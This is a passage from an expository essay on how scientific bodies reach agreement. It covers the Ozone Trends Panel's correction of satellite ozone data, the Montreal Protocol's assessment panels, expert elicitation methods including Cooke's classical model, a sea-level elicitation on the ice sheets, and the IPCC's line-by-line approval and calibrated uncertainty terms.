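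Suppose the plate had lost 5% more of its reflectivity at the short wavelength than at the long one, and the analysts allowed for only 3%. Their corrected ratio would be too high by a factor of 0.97/0.95, or about 2%. The Earth would appear 2% too bright at the short wavelength, as if there were less ozone to absorb the light. The plate kept darkening, so the error grew and looked like a decline in ozone. The two satellite instruments agreed, but this was no evidence that either was right, because they used the same plate.

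### How the ground stations exposed it

The ground stations used Dobson instruments, which measure the total ozone overhead by comparing different ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight. Agencies in many countries ran them, some carelessly. A reference instrument made the network usable. Walter Komhyr of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had looked after it since the early 1960s, long before the public worried about ozone, and from 1970 it was the standard against which other stations checked their own.

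Neil Harris, then one of Rowland's doctoral students, did the panel's trend analysis for the ground stations. He told Brysse that the NASA scientists arrived at the first meeting fairly confident in their satellite. Komhyr did not explain himself well, but his account of his calibrations worried them enough that Richard McPeters of NASA went home and ran careful tests, which showed that the plate was unstable. At a later meeting, Komhyr spent about an hour going through his records while the others tried and failed to find a mistake. Harris thought this was stricter than journal review, in which a couple of referees read a paper and cannot question its author face to face.

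The panel then rescaled the satellite data to match Dobson readings taken at nearly the same time and place in the Northern Hemisphere. The rescaled data showed that ozone between latitudes 53° south and 53° north had fallen by about 2 to 3% from October 1978 to October 1985, compared with the roughly 7% implied by the original claim. Part of this smaller decline was natural, because the Sun had gone from the active to the quiet phase of its cycle, which models predicted would lower ozone by 0.7 to 2%. Temperature provided a separate check. Ozone warms the upper stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, and the air between 45 and 55 kilometres had cooled by only about 1.7°C since 1979. That was consistent with an ozone loss of less than 10%, whereas a loss of 3% a year would have added up to about twice that.

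Once the panel had rescaled the satellite record to match the ground stations, it could no longer count the satellites as independent support for the ground trend. That support came later, when McPeters and Komhyr, who had begun on opposite sides of the dispute, compared the satellite with the reference instrument over eight summers at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They published the result in *Long-term changes in the total ozone mapping spectrometer* (1991). The satellite readings had held steady until about 1983, but were 3% too low by 1986 and almost 7% too low by 1989. A new version of the data, corrected using the satellite's own measurements, showed almost no drift.

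Rejecting the satellite trend made the panel's other findings more believable. A group that wanted to frighten governments would have kept its largest estimate of ozone loss, and NASA gained nothing by admitting a fault in its own instrument. Because the panel had just rejected a false claim of ozone loss, its members' agreement on another claim they examined passed Goldman's test for counting as evidence.

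### The loss in winter

That claim was based on data from the ground stations. Earlier analysts had found no clear trend in these records, partly because they looked for a single trend across the whole year. Ozone varies more in winter than in summer, and standard statistical methods give more variable months less weight. The yearly figure therefore mostly reflected summer, when the loss was smallest.

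Harris took the ozone measurements made at Arosa in Switzerland since 1926 and compared each month's average before 1970 with its average afterwards. He found that winter ozone had fallen, and saw a similar pattern in figures from Bismarck, Edmonton and other stations. Meanwhile Rumen Bojkov corrected or discarded bad data in the station records. Using the cleaner data, and allowing for the solar cycle and a regular shift in tropical winds, the panel found that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2%, with larger losses further north. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) describes this as the first analysis to show a statistically significant decline.

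So the reanalysis corrected errors in both directions. Satellite analysts had exaggerated the loss, and earlier users of the ground records had overlooked it.

Models that included CFCs and other gases predicted winter losses of only 0.8 to 2.0% at northern latitudes, less than the stations had measured, and the Ozone Trends Panel concluded that these gases might explain the northern decline "wholly, or in part". The panel was much firmer about Antarctica, where more than half the ozone overhead had disappeared in spring, including 95% of the ozone at some altitudes. It wrote that the weight of evidence there "strongly indicates that manmade chlorine species are primarily responsible".

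The Antarctic case was stronger because scientists had found the missing chemistry. During the dark polar winter, winds isolate a mass of very cold air in which thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles convert stable chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns. Measurements showed 50 to 100 times the usual amount of reactive chlorine. Together with bromine, this chlorine could account for 60 to 100% of the rapid ozone loss in September 1987.

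### Whether consensus produced the treaty

The dates in the ozone case do not fit very well with the account people often give, in which scientists agreed and governments then acted.

| Date | Science | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, a framework treaty without limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic loss | |
| 1986 | *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* comes out; the Ozone Trends Panel starts work in October | The United States proposes strict controls |
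| September 1987 | Research aircraft are still flying over Antarctica to find the cause | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel releases its main findings | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1989 | First assessment for the Protocol | |
| June 1990 | | Governments agree in London to phase CFCs out |

The Montreal Protocol committed governments to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By 1986, most experts accepted the forecast that steady growth in CFC emissions would eventually cause serious ozone losses. But when governments signed the protocol, experts had not yet agreed on what was destroying ozone over Antarctica, or that ozone was falling anywhere else, so agreement on those points cannot have caused the treaty.

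Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the negotiations, that authoritative assessments influenced governments in a way that individual results did not, even when those results were well known. An assessment limited what negotiators could plausibly claim. After *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a delegation could still call controls too expensive, but it had trouble arguing that unlimited growth in CFC emissions was safe.

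Haas gives more of the credit to people. He describes an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted regulation. They persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. By his account, they affected the timing and strictness of the rules, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. His evidence includes more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 and files from UNEP and the US State Department. Interviews given just after a success may exaggerate the participants' role, although the files provide some check on that.

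The two accounts are compatible, and each helps explain what the other leaves out. The same assessment was available in Washington, London and Paris, yet the British and French governments resisted strict controls well into 1987, so the assessment alone cannot explain why some governments moved first. Haas's network helps explain that. But his network included officials who already favoured regulation, so its success is weak evidence that expert agreement alone moves governments. Committed officials probably succeeded because they could point to an assessment that their opponents could not easily dismiss.

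The panel's findings are more likely to have caused the next step, DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. In 1975 DuPont had publicly promised to do so if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel released its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. The company did not have to take the findings on trust, because its chief scientific adviser on CFCs, Mack McFarland, was on the panel. Harris recalled that McFarland asked some of the most useful questions about the instruments.

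Commercial motives also mattered. The Protocol was already set to eliminate half the CFC market, and a complete phase-out would create demand for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to sell. These motives explain why the company could afford to give up CFCs, but they had existed since September, and it was still refusing to do so eleven days before the panel announced its findings, so the findings best explain the timing of its decision.

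The head of the EPA called for a total ban on CFCs in September 1988, the twelve countries of the European Community agreed to one in March 1989, and 93 countries agreed on a phase-out in June 1990.

### Assessment as a treaty obligation

The negotiators in Montreal expected the science to change, so they wrote regular reviews into the treaty. Under Article 6, the member governments must assess the controls "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical, and economic information", starting in 1990 and then at least every four years. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Another clause made the reviews much more useful by letting the parties adopt faster cuts by vote for chemicals the treaty already covers. The new schedule then binds every member without fresh ratification. Adding a new chemical still takes a formal amendment.

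UNEP set up four panels in October 1988, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the last two. The science panel wrote its report between January and June 1989 to meet the treaty's timetable. In July, 43 scientists from 14 countries reviewed the draft in Les Diablerets, Switzerland. One of the report's four main findings was that the models used for earlier assessments had serious gaps, including the chemistry of polar clouds.

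The process has since become larger and more formal. For WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998), 124 scientists reviewed the chapters by post, and 73 people then met to discuss the authors' replies and write the executive summary. Scientists settle the wording of the ozone summaries themselves, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line.

Harris saw a drawback in this formality. His own analysis first appeared in the panel's report and was otherwise published only in his thesis. He doubted that a modern assessment would accept it. For the 2026 edition, NOAA's timetable required journals to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June. The rule excludes untested work, but it would also have excluded the winter trend. Harris also worried that the growing workload was driving away university scientists, who get no extra pay or time for it, and leaving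 the job to employees of government laboratories. Those employees may be just as good, but assessors drawn from a narrower pool are more likely to overlook the same things.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has a different job, which is to tell governments for which uses industry can replace a chemical, how soon and at what cost. The people who know this are often engineers at the companies concerned, so the panel and its committees recruited them despite the conflict of interest. Electronics firms, for example, had used a CFC to clean circuit boards and thought it hard to replace. Engineers from the industry found that they could clean many boards with water, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Parson considers this panel central to the treaty's success. Each tightening of the rules gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, their engineers brought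 the results to the panel, and its reports showed governments that they could tighten the rules again.

CFC makers also paid for some of the science. In 1989, fifteen of them sponsored a study of possible substitutes, which involved more than 50 scientists. That year's assessment drew on the study heavily for one chapter and included its papers as a second volume, so readers could at least see what the companies had contributed. The same programme helped to publish WMO's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988).

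Governments still use both panels. In July 2026 the technology panel gave them its first estimate of the money developing countries would need for the next three years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). In November governments agreed on $695 million. At the same meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they asked the science panel for further work on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions can explain. Here the repeated assessments check whether governments' own figures are true, which a single verdict could not do.

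### The 2026 assessment

The latest edition is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a joint product of WMO, UNEP and other bodies. The executive summary was finished after a meeting in Geneva in July, and the full report is due at the end of December. Besides ozone and the chemicals that destroy it, the assessment covers the effects of injecting particles into the stratosphere, which some scientists have proposed as a way to cool the planet. The panel already had the right experts for this question, which Molina and Rowland had no reason to consider in 1974.

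The previous edition, from 2022, projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). It also reported unexpectedly large emissions of some CFCs that the treaty still allows factories to use as raw material for other chemicals. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that such emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

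The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. NASA veteran Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

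Scientists need long, well-calibrated records like Komhyr's to distinguish the effects of weather on ozone from its recovery. WMO warned in September 2026 that scientists were losing the ability to track the recovery as the monitoring network shrank, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November meeting, governments discussed new stations to measure the controlled gases in poorly covered regions, mostly in the Global South. They acknowledged that the gaps mattered but could not agree on how host countries would run the stations, and adopted no decision.

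## Drawing probabilities from experts when data are missing

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts when there are no measurements to consult, because the event lies in the future or has hardly ever happened. The Ozone Trends Panel could settle its dispute by going back to the measurements, but nobody can measure how much ice Antarctica will lose by 2100. Engineers planning a sea wall need an estimate of that loss now, and they need to know how far off it might be.

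Expert elicitation produces statements of belief. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations on climate and energy since the 1990s, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. He recommends it for decisions that must be made before the research can be done. Experts also tend to be too confident in their beliefs. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), describes studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value, but the ranges contained it perhaps as little as 65% of the time.

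### From a question to a range

An elicitation starts with a quantity that somebody could in principle measure, worded so that all the experts read it the same way. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a British government project to estimate how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. The organisers split that number into today's illness rate, the age group's future population, and the percentage change in the rate. They had good figures for the first two, so the experts had to judge only the percentage change.

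Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification with experts*, review the evidence behind each step and find little of it. The usual advice is to recruit four to ten experts. In a group smaller than five, one eccentric answer can shift the average a lot, while beyond twelve each new member adds very little. Studies have found no correlation between people's credentials or standing among colleagues and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts, so fame is a poor guide to whom to invite. Hanea and colleagues instead recommend a mix of knowledge, age and experience, which is close to Miller's demand for diversity.

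Few scientists have had to state a 5% point, so the organisers train them with practice questions. Nobody has properly measured how much the training helps, but an elicitation can fail without it. The European Food Safety Authority emailed experts written instructions when it first tried one elicitation method. O'Hagan reports that the experts' answers made it clear they had either not read or not understood them.

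The order of the questions matters because people's estimates stay close to the first number they hear. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people attending his courses by asking them about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. Half gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. The others answered in the reverse order. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities for both figures.

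Interviewers therefore tend to ask for the extremes before the best estimate, and they press experts on whether those extremes are wide enough. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who says the drive to the airport could take 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers an hour-long trip that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes.

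Averaging the end points of experts' ranges is a bad way to combine them, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) show in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6. This range is as narrow as either original, yet both experts think the value probably lies outside it. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both original ranges possible.

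### Combining by discussion

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They used it to forecast what Soviet nuclear strikes would do to American defences, according to *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method*, one of many medical studies that have since used the method. A moderator sends the panel a questionnaire, summarises the replies, and returns the summary so that everyone can revise their answers. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* gives three rounds as typical, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three with 272 AI experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panellists are anonymous to each other, though not to the moderator, so a senior or forceful member is less likely to dominate.

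The group's answer can influence experts even when they respond anonymously. Experts who see that most of the panel disagrees with them may learn something from it or may simply move towards the middle, and the answers converge either way. In many Delphi studies, the organisers also decide beforehand what level of agreement will end the rounds, so some of the final agreement comes from the stopping rule. By Goldman's test, the private answers from the first round are better evidence of independent agreement than those from the last, and careful organisers publish both.

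The limited evidence on how far experts yield to one another is fairly reassuring. It comes from the IDEA protocol, a method related to Delphi in which experts answer privately, discuss their reasons and then answer privately again. Hanea and colleagues report that experts stayed close to their first answers and changed them only when they heard good reasons, and that discussion usually improved the group's judgment. But there are few data sets, and panelists who see only the average of the other answers have less to reason with.

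In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), experts discuss their judgements openly, usually face to face. Before the workshop, the organisers compile the evidence into a dossier so that nobody relies only on what comes to mind. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median, and usually the quartiles, which together with the median divide the range into four equally likely parts. The facilitator then reveals all the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences. Finally, the experts agree on one distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer might believe after hearing them all, even if it matches none of their own views. O'Hagan says that his groups have never failed to agree when he describes the task this way.

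This is consensus much as Miller describes it, a position that the members let stand while keeping their own opinions. A reader may find it hard to judge how they reached it. In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a probability of 20% to a rise of more than 4% in the illness rate, although only one of the five experts had privately given a probability below 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had reasons for keeping the lower figure, but that the official record omits them. A reader who has only the record cannot tell whether the group learned something from the discussion or merely became more confident by talking.

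### Combining by score

Expert judgment had remained "something of an embarrassment" to scientists since the Delphi studies of the 1960s, according to Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment*. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, responded in the late 1980s with a method that tests the experts. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest and seed questions from their own field to which only the analyst knows the answers.

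For every question, an expert states a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the 5% point, an even chance of lying below the 50% point, and so on. The three points cut the possible answers into four intervals, and over many questions the truth should fall into them in the shares *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s* be the shares in which it actually fell. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the gap between the two as

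$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

An interval that caught no answers adds nothing to the sum. *I* is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is

$$C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right)$$

where the chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom describes roughly how large 2*NI* would be through bad luck alone. *C* is therefore the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Here are two experts who have each answered ten seed questions.

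| | Below 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% point | 2*NI* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Ann | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

Ann's ranges should have missed about one answer in ten, but they missed six in total. A calibrated expert would do that badly about twice in a thousand tries. Ben's ranges missed one, as expected.

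Calibration alone would be easy to exploit. An expert who gave enormously wide ranges, with five true answers on each side of the median and none outside, would still score 0.55 on ten questions. So Cooke also rewards narrow ranges, through an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest span that contains every expert's points and the true answer, and extends it a little, usually by 10% at each end. If *r* gives the share of that span which each of an expert's four intervals covers, the information score is the average over all seed questions of

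$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100. An expert with points at 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with points at 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration has much more influence on the weight, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands and information scores vary much less. Even if Ann has the narrow ranges and Ben the wide ones, Ann gets only about half of one per cent of the total weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one at which the weighted average of the experts' distributions scores best on the seed questions. This often leaves most of the panel, including some good performers, with no weight.

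In theory, the cut-off also ensures that experts maximise their expected long-run score only by stating what they really believe. However, many studies have only about ten seed questions, which may be too few for this long-run result to apply.

### Whether the weights help

Cooke and colleagues assembled 49 studies carried out since 2006. Only 133 of the 516 experts in these studies had a calibration score above 0.05, but most panels had one or two who did. Performance weighting relies on finding these experts instead of giving everyone equal weight.

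The early comparisons of the two methods favoured Cooke's. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they judged the combined forecasts by Cooke's own formula, and on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. Both choices gave his method an advantage.

To avoid testing the weights on the same questions used to set them, Cooke and colleagues set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. They tried every possible split and averaged the results. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, and the typical ratio between the two methods' scores was 1.63. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. This probability is somewhat too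 low because it treats the studies as independent, although six of them concerned grants for enrolling American children in health insurance.

Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on information but slightly lower on calibration, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. In the combined score, the gain in information outweighs the loss in calibration. Someone building a flood barrier might still reasonably prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow is more dangerous for them than one that is too wide.

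Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If differences in scores were just luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence of lasting differences between experts, although it does not establish that Cooke's formula weights experts correctly.

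O'Hagan points out that all these tests use seed questions to predict other seed questions, never the quantities the study was about. He also doubts that anyone can judge a 5% or 95% point reliably. In a small experiment, he asked people for a time by which they were either 95% sure or almost certain that a taxi journey would be over. The average answer was about 90 minutes for both wordings. SHELF avoids the problem by using quartiles.

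Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, identifies another flaw. Several seed questions may ask about the same indicator in different regions. If an unexpected event shifts the indicator in all of them, an expert misses every question for the same reason, but the formula counts each miss separately. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. The problem is similar to that of Condorcet's judges relying on a shared source, but here the dependence is among the questions.

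Cooke defends assuming independence between an expert's answers as a choice, because the decision-maker wants experts who do not need to learn from one answer how to give the next. But Calleo shows that even an ideal expert's errors would be correlated if the answers had a common cause. The practical effect looks moderate, since for plausible degrees of dependence, correcting the scores would shift more than 5% of the weight among experts in 29 to 44% of 45 published studies.

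Nobody has yet run a large trial comparing whole methods. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, used three experts, too few to support firm conclusions. According to Hanea and colleagues, the SHELF group's agreed judgment in that study was better than the experts' individual first estimates. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also found a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice of method. On present evidence, Cooke's model has the best record because its users ask seed questions, which can prove them wrong. A SHELF or Delphi group could answer seed questions too.

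### Twenty-two experts on the ice sheets

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty in forecasts of sea level. Computer models of them leave out or simplify some important processes, and satellite records of them cover only a few decades. In 2018 a team that included Cooke held two-day workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, and asked 22 experts how much the ice sheets would add to future sea-level rise. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

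The experts considered three processes: snow building up, ice flowing into the sea, and meltwater running off. They estimated each process on the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, if the world warmed by 2°C or by 5°C by 2100. For each of the resulting 72 quantities, they gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They also answered 16 seed questions about glaciology. In total, they answered more than twice as many questions a day as the 20 described as reasonable in one guide to elicitation.

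The experts then had to say how the processes were connected. For example, they had to estimate the chance that meltwater would be above its 95th percentile if ice flow from Greenland was above its own. That chance is 5% if the processes are unrelated, but much higher if one cause drives both. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, later reworked the experts' answers with more flexible mathematics and again found that the links made very high values more likely.

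The table gives the combined contribution of the ice sheets to sea level since 2000, in centimetres, using performance weights.

| Year | 2°C: median | 2°C: 5% to 95% | 5°C: median | 5°C: 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 1 to 27 | 12 | 1 to 38 |
| 2100 | 26 | 3 to 81 | 51 | 7 to 178 |
| 2200 | 72 | 5 to 231 | 130 | 5 to 750 |
| 2300 | 120 | 0 to 426 | 225 | 14 to 988 |

The ranges stretch much further upwards than downwards. At the low end, extra snowfall over Antarctica offsets much of the melting. At the high end, parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level become unstable. On average, Greenland contributes most by 2100 in the warmer world, but in the worst tenth of outcomes West Antarctica does. After Bamber and colleagues added the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers, the experts' combined judgment for 5°C of warming gave slightly more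 than one chance in twenty of a rise above two metres this century. The team advised planners to allow for such a rise.

The IPCC's 2013 assessment put the ice sheets' likely contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 at 6 to 35 centimetres under high emissions. For comparable warming, the elicitation put the upper end of the likely range at 94 centimetres. Its experts were also less certain than those in a similar exercise a few years earlier, despite advances in research. Glaciologists had discovered new ways ice could collapse but had not kept up in working out how likely these were. A procedure that pressed experts to agree on a narrow range might have hidden this growing uncertainty.

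The numbers depend heavily on a few people. When Cooke and colleagues tested this study by setting weights with 13 of the 16 seed questions at a time, only 8 of the 20 experts in the data set ever received any weight. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions were used. Cooke and colleagues concede that such tests support the method in general but no particular set of weights. The published forecast used all 16 questions, which should make it steadier, but a planner would be wise to also ask for the version that weights all experts equally.

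### When good scores are not enough

Seed questions must have answers that somebody can check soon, so they mostly concern things that scientists have already measured. But the upper end of the sea-level forecast depends on ice collapses that may have no precedent in the satellite record. An expert who is well calibrated about last year's melting can still be badly calibrated about such collapses. Hanea and colleagues call it paramount that seed questions represent the questions the experts are needed to answer, but admit that little is known about how to ensure this.

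No weighting of experts can supply an idea that nobody on the panel has had. The ozone models all lacked the chemistry of polar clouds, and a panel of the people who built them would have lacked it too, however well its members scored. Morgan gives an example from physics, which has better measurements than almost any other field. For more than two decades, the recommended value for the speed of light had a margin of error that excluded the value accepted today.

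Morgan mainly objects to combining the experts' answers at all. Suppose half a panel thinks the ice is stable and expects 20 centimetres of sea-level rise, while the other half thinks it will collapse and expects 150. Averaging their distributions might give a midpoint of 85, which neither half considers likely. Morgan would rather print the distributions side by side, with experts chosen to cover every major school of thought. Officials usually want a single curve, and if they do not get one they may pick the expert who suits them. But a body that publishes only the curve certifies an agreement that may not exist, and it could include the individual answers with little extra work.

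Morgan's 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also asks which topics have any experts to consult. People may know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to predict it. Morgan thinks this is more likely the further a question moves from natural science towards the behaviour of people and societies. The team gave the ice-sheet experts temperatures to work from instead of emissions, so they did not have to guess how much coal the world would burn. Its own reason was to separate judgments about the ice from judgments about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. The resulting forecast for 5°C applies only if that much warming occurs.

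## Agreeing the wording with governments, as the climate panel does

A government can more easily ignore a forecast from 22 ice-sheet experts, however well they score on seed questions, than a statement its own delegates have accepted. The IPCC therefore finishes each main report with line-by-line approval, in which governments and the scientists who drafted the summary agree on every sentence. The IPCC has 195 member governments, and the scientists who write for it are volunteers.

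### From outline to plenary

In every cycle, three working groups each write a report, one on the physical science of climate change, one on its impacts and one on cutting emissions. A shorter synthesis follows. Under the IPCC's rules, as last amended (IPCC 2013), experts first meet to draft an outline of a report. Governments then agree the scope, outline, schedule and budget.

Governments can influence a report years before it has any text. Experts planning the current cycle proposed a long heading about moving from "unabated fossil fuels" to electricity and clean energy. It ended up as "Energy transitions", according to Science|Business' *Viewpoint*. Authors may still write about fossil fuels under the vaguer heading, but they no longer have to.

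Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The scientists who run each working group choose from the nominees and may add others known for their publications. Each team should cover a range of scientific views, mix newcomers with veterans, and include at least one author from a developing country, normally two or more.

The authors work mainly from published research. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who don't write any of it but check that the authors deal with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors and drew 78,007 comments.

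The working group's leaders draft a summary for policymakers. Governments comment on it in writing and then send delegates to a plenary that usually lasts about a week. The chair takes the summary one sentence at a time and asks for objections. If a delegate objects, authors and governments look for other wording, often in a smaller group. The sentence passes once nobody opposes it.

The written rules give the authors no veto, although people often describe them as having one. The rules provide only that the lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. In practice the authors attend the meeting, and chairs do not accept wording that the authors say contradicts the chapters. A government will therefore struggle to insert a false sentence, but it can still get accurate material removed by refusing to agree to it until the others give way. In Berlin in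 2014, delegates could not agree on charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, and the charts were dropped from the summary, though the data stayed in the full report.

Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole rather than approving them line by line. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), acceptance means that they consider the contents comprehensive, objective and balanced.

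### Words for certainty

Delegates could argue at length about a word like "probably", so the IPCC uses calibrated language, in which each term has a fixed meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors two scales, the first of which expresses likelihood.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
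| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

\* Extra terms for use when appropriate.

The probability ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". When authors call a range of values "likely", they allow up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it.

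The second scale rates confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but there is no formula for it. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors state a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of these holds, they do so where they can and otherwise report the two grades. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the grades.

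Confidence differs from probability, since someone who has examined a coin can be very confident that heads is about as likely as not. When authors give a likelihood without mentioning confidence, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that authors write down their own judgments before discussing them, as experts do in the Sheffield framework.

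Only 27% of the 10,000 people tested in 24 countries interpreted the terms as intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. In an example from Fordham University, most people took a statement that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent to mean a probability of around 70%, when it meant at least 90%. By contrast, EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that readers overestimate low probabilities.

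Printing numbers beside the words raised the share of correct readings in the 24-country study to 40%. Where the numbers appear matters a good deal. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on a similar scale that American intelligence agencies use. Readings matched the intended meaning 66% of the time when the numbers were in brackets after each term, and 32% when people saw no numbers. Putting the numbers in a table one click away helped little. IPCC summaries usually explain the scale in a footnote.

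The IPCC has kept its 2010 framework for describing uncertainty despite complaints that authors apply it inconsistently. *Confident, likely, or both?* found that three later special reports continued a trend towards using more confidence terms. That makes it less useful to add numbers in brackets after the terms, because confidence terms have no numerical definitions.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

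Other researchers have counted how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, or how many papers support that conclusion. The IPCC's authors assess the evidence instead, and governments have approved a stronger statement about human influence in each successive report.

| Year | Finding on the human role | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural; clear detection is probably a decade or more away | No fixed scale |
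| 1995 | There is "a discernible human influence on global climate" | "The balance of evidence suggests" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Likely (then 66–90%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely |
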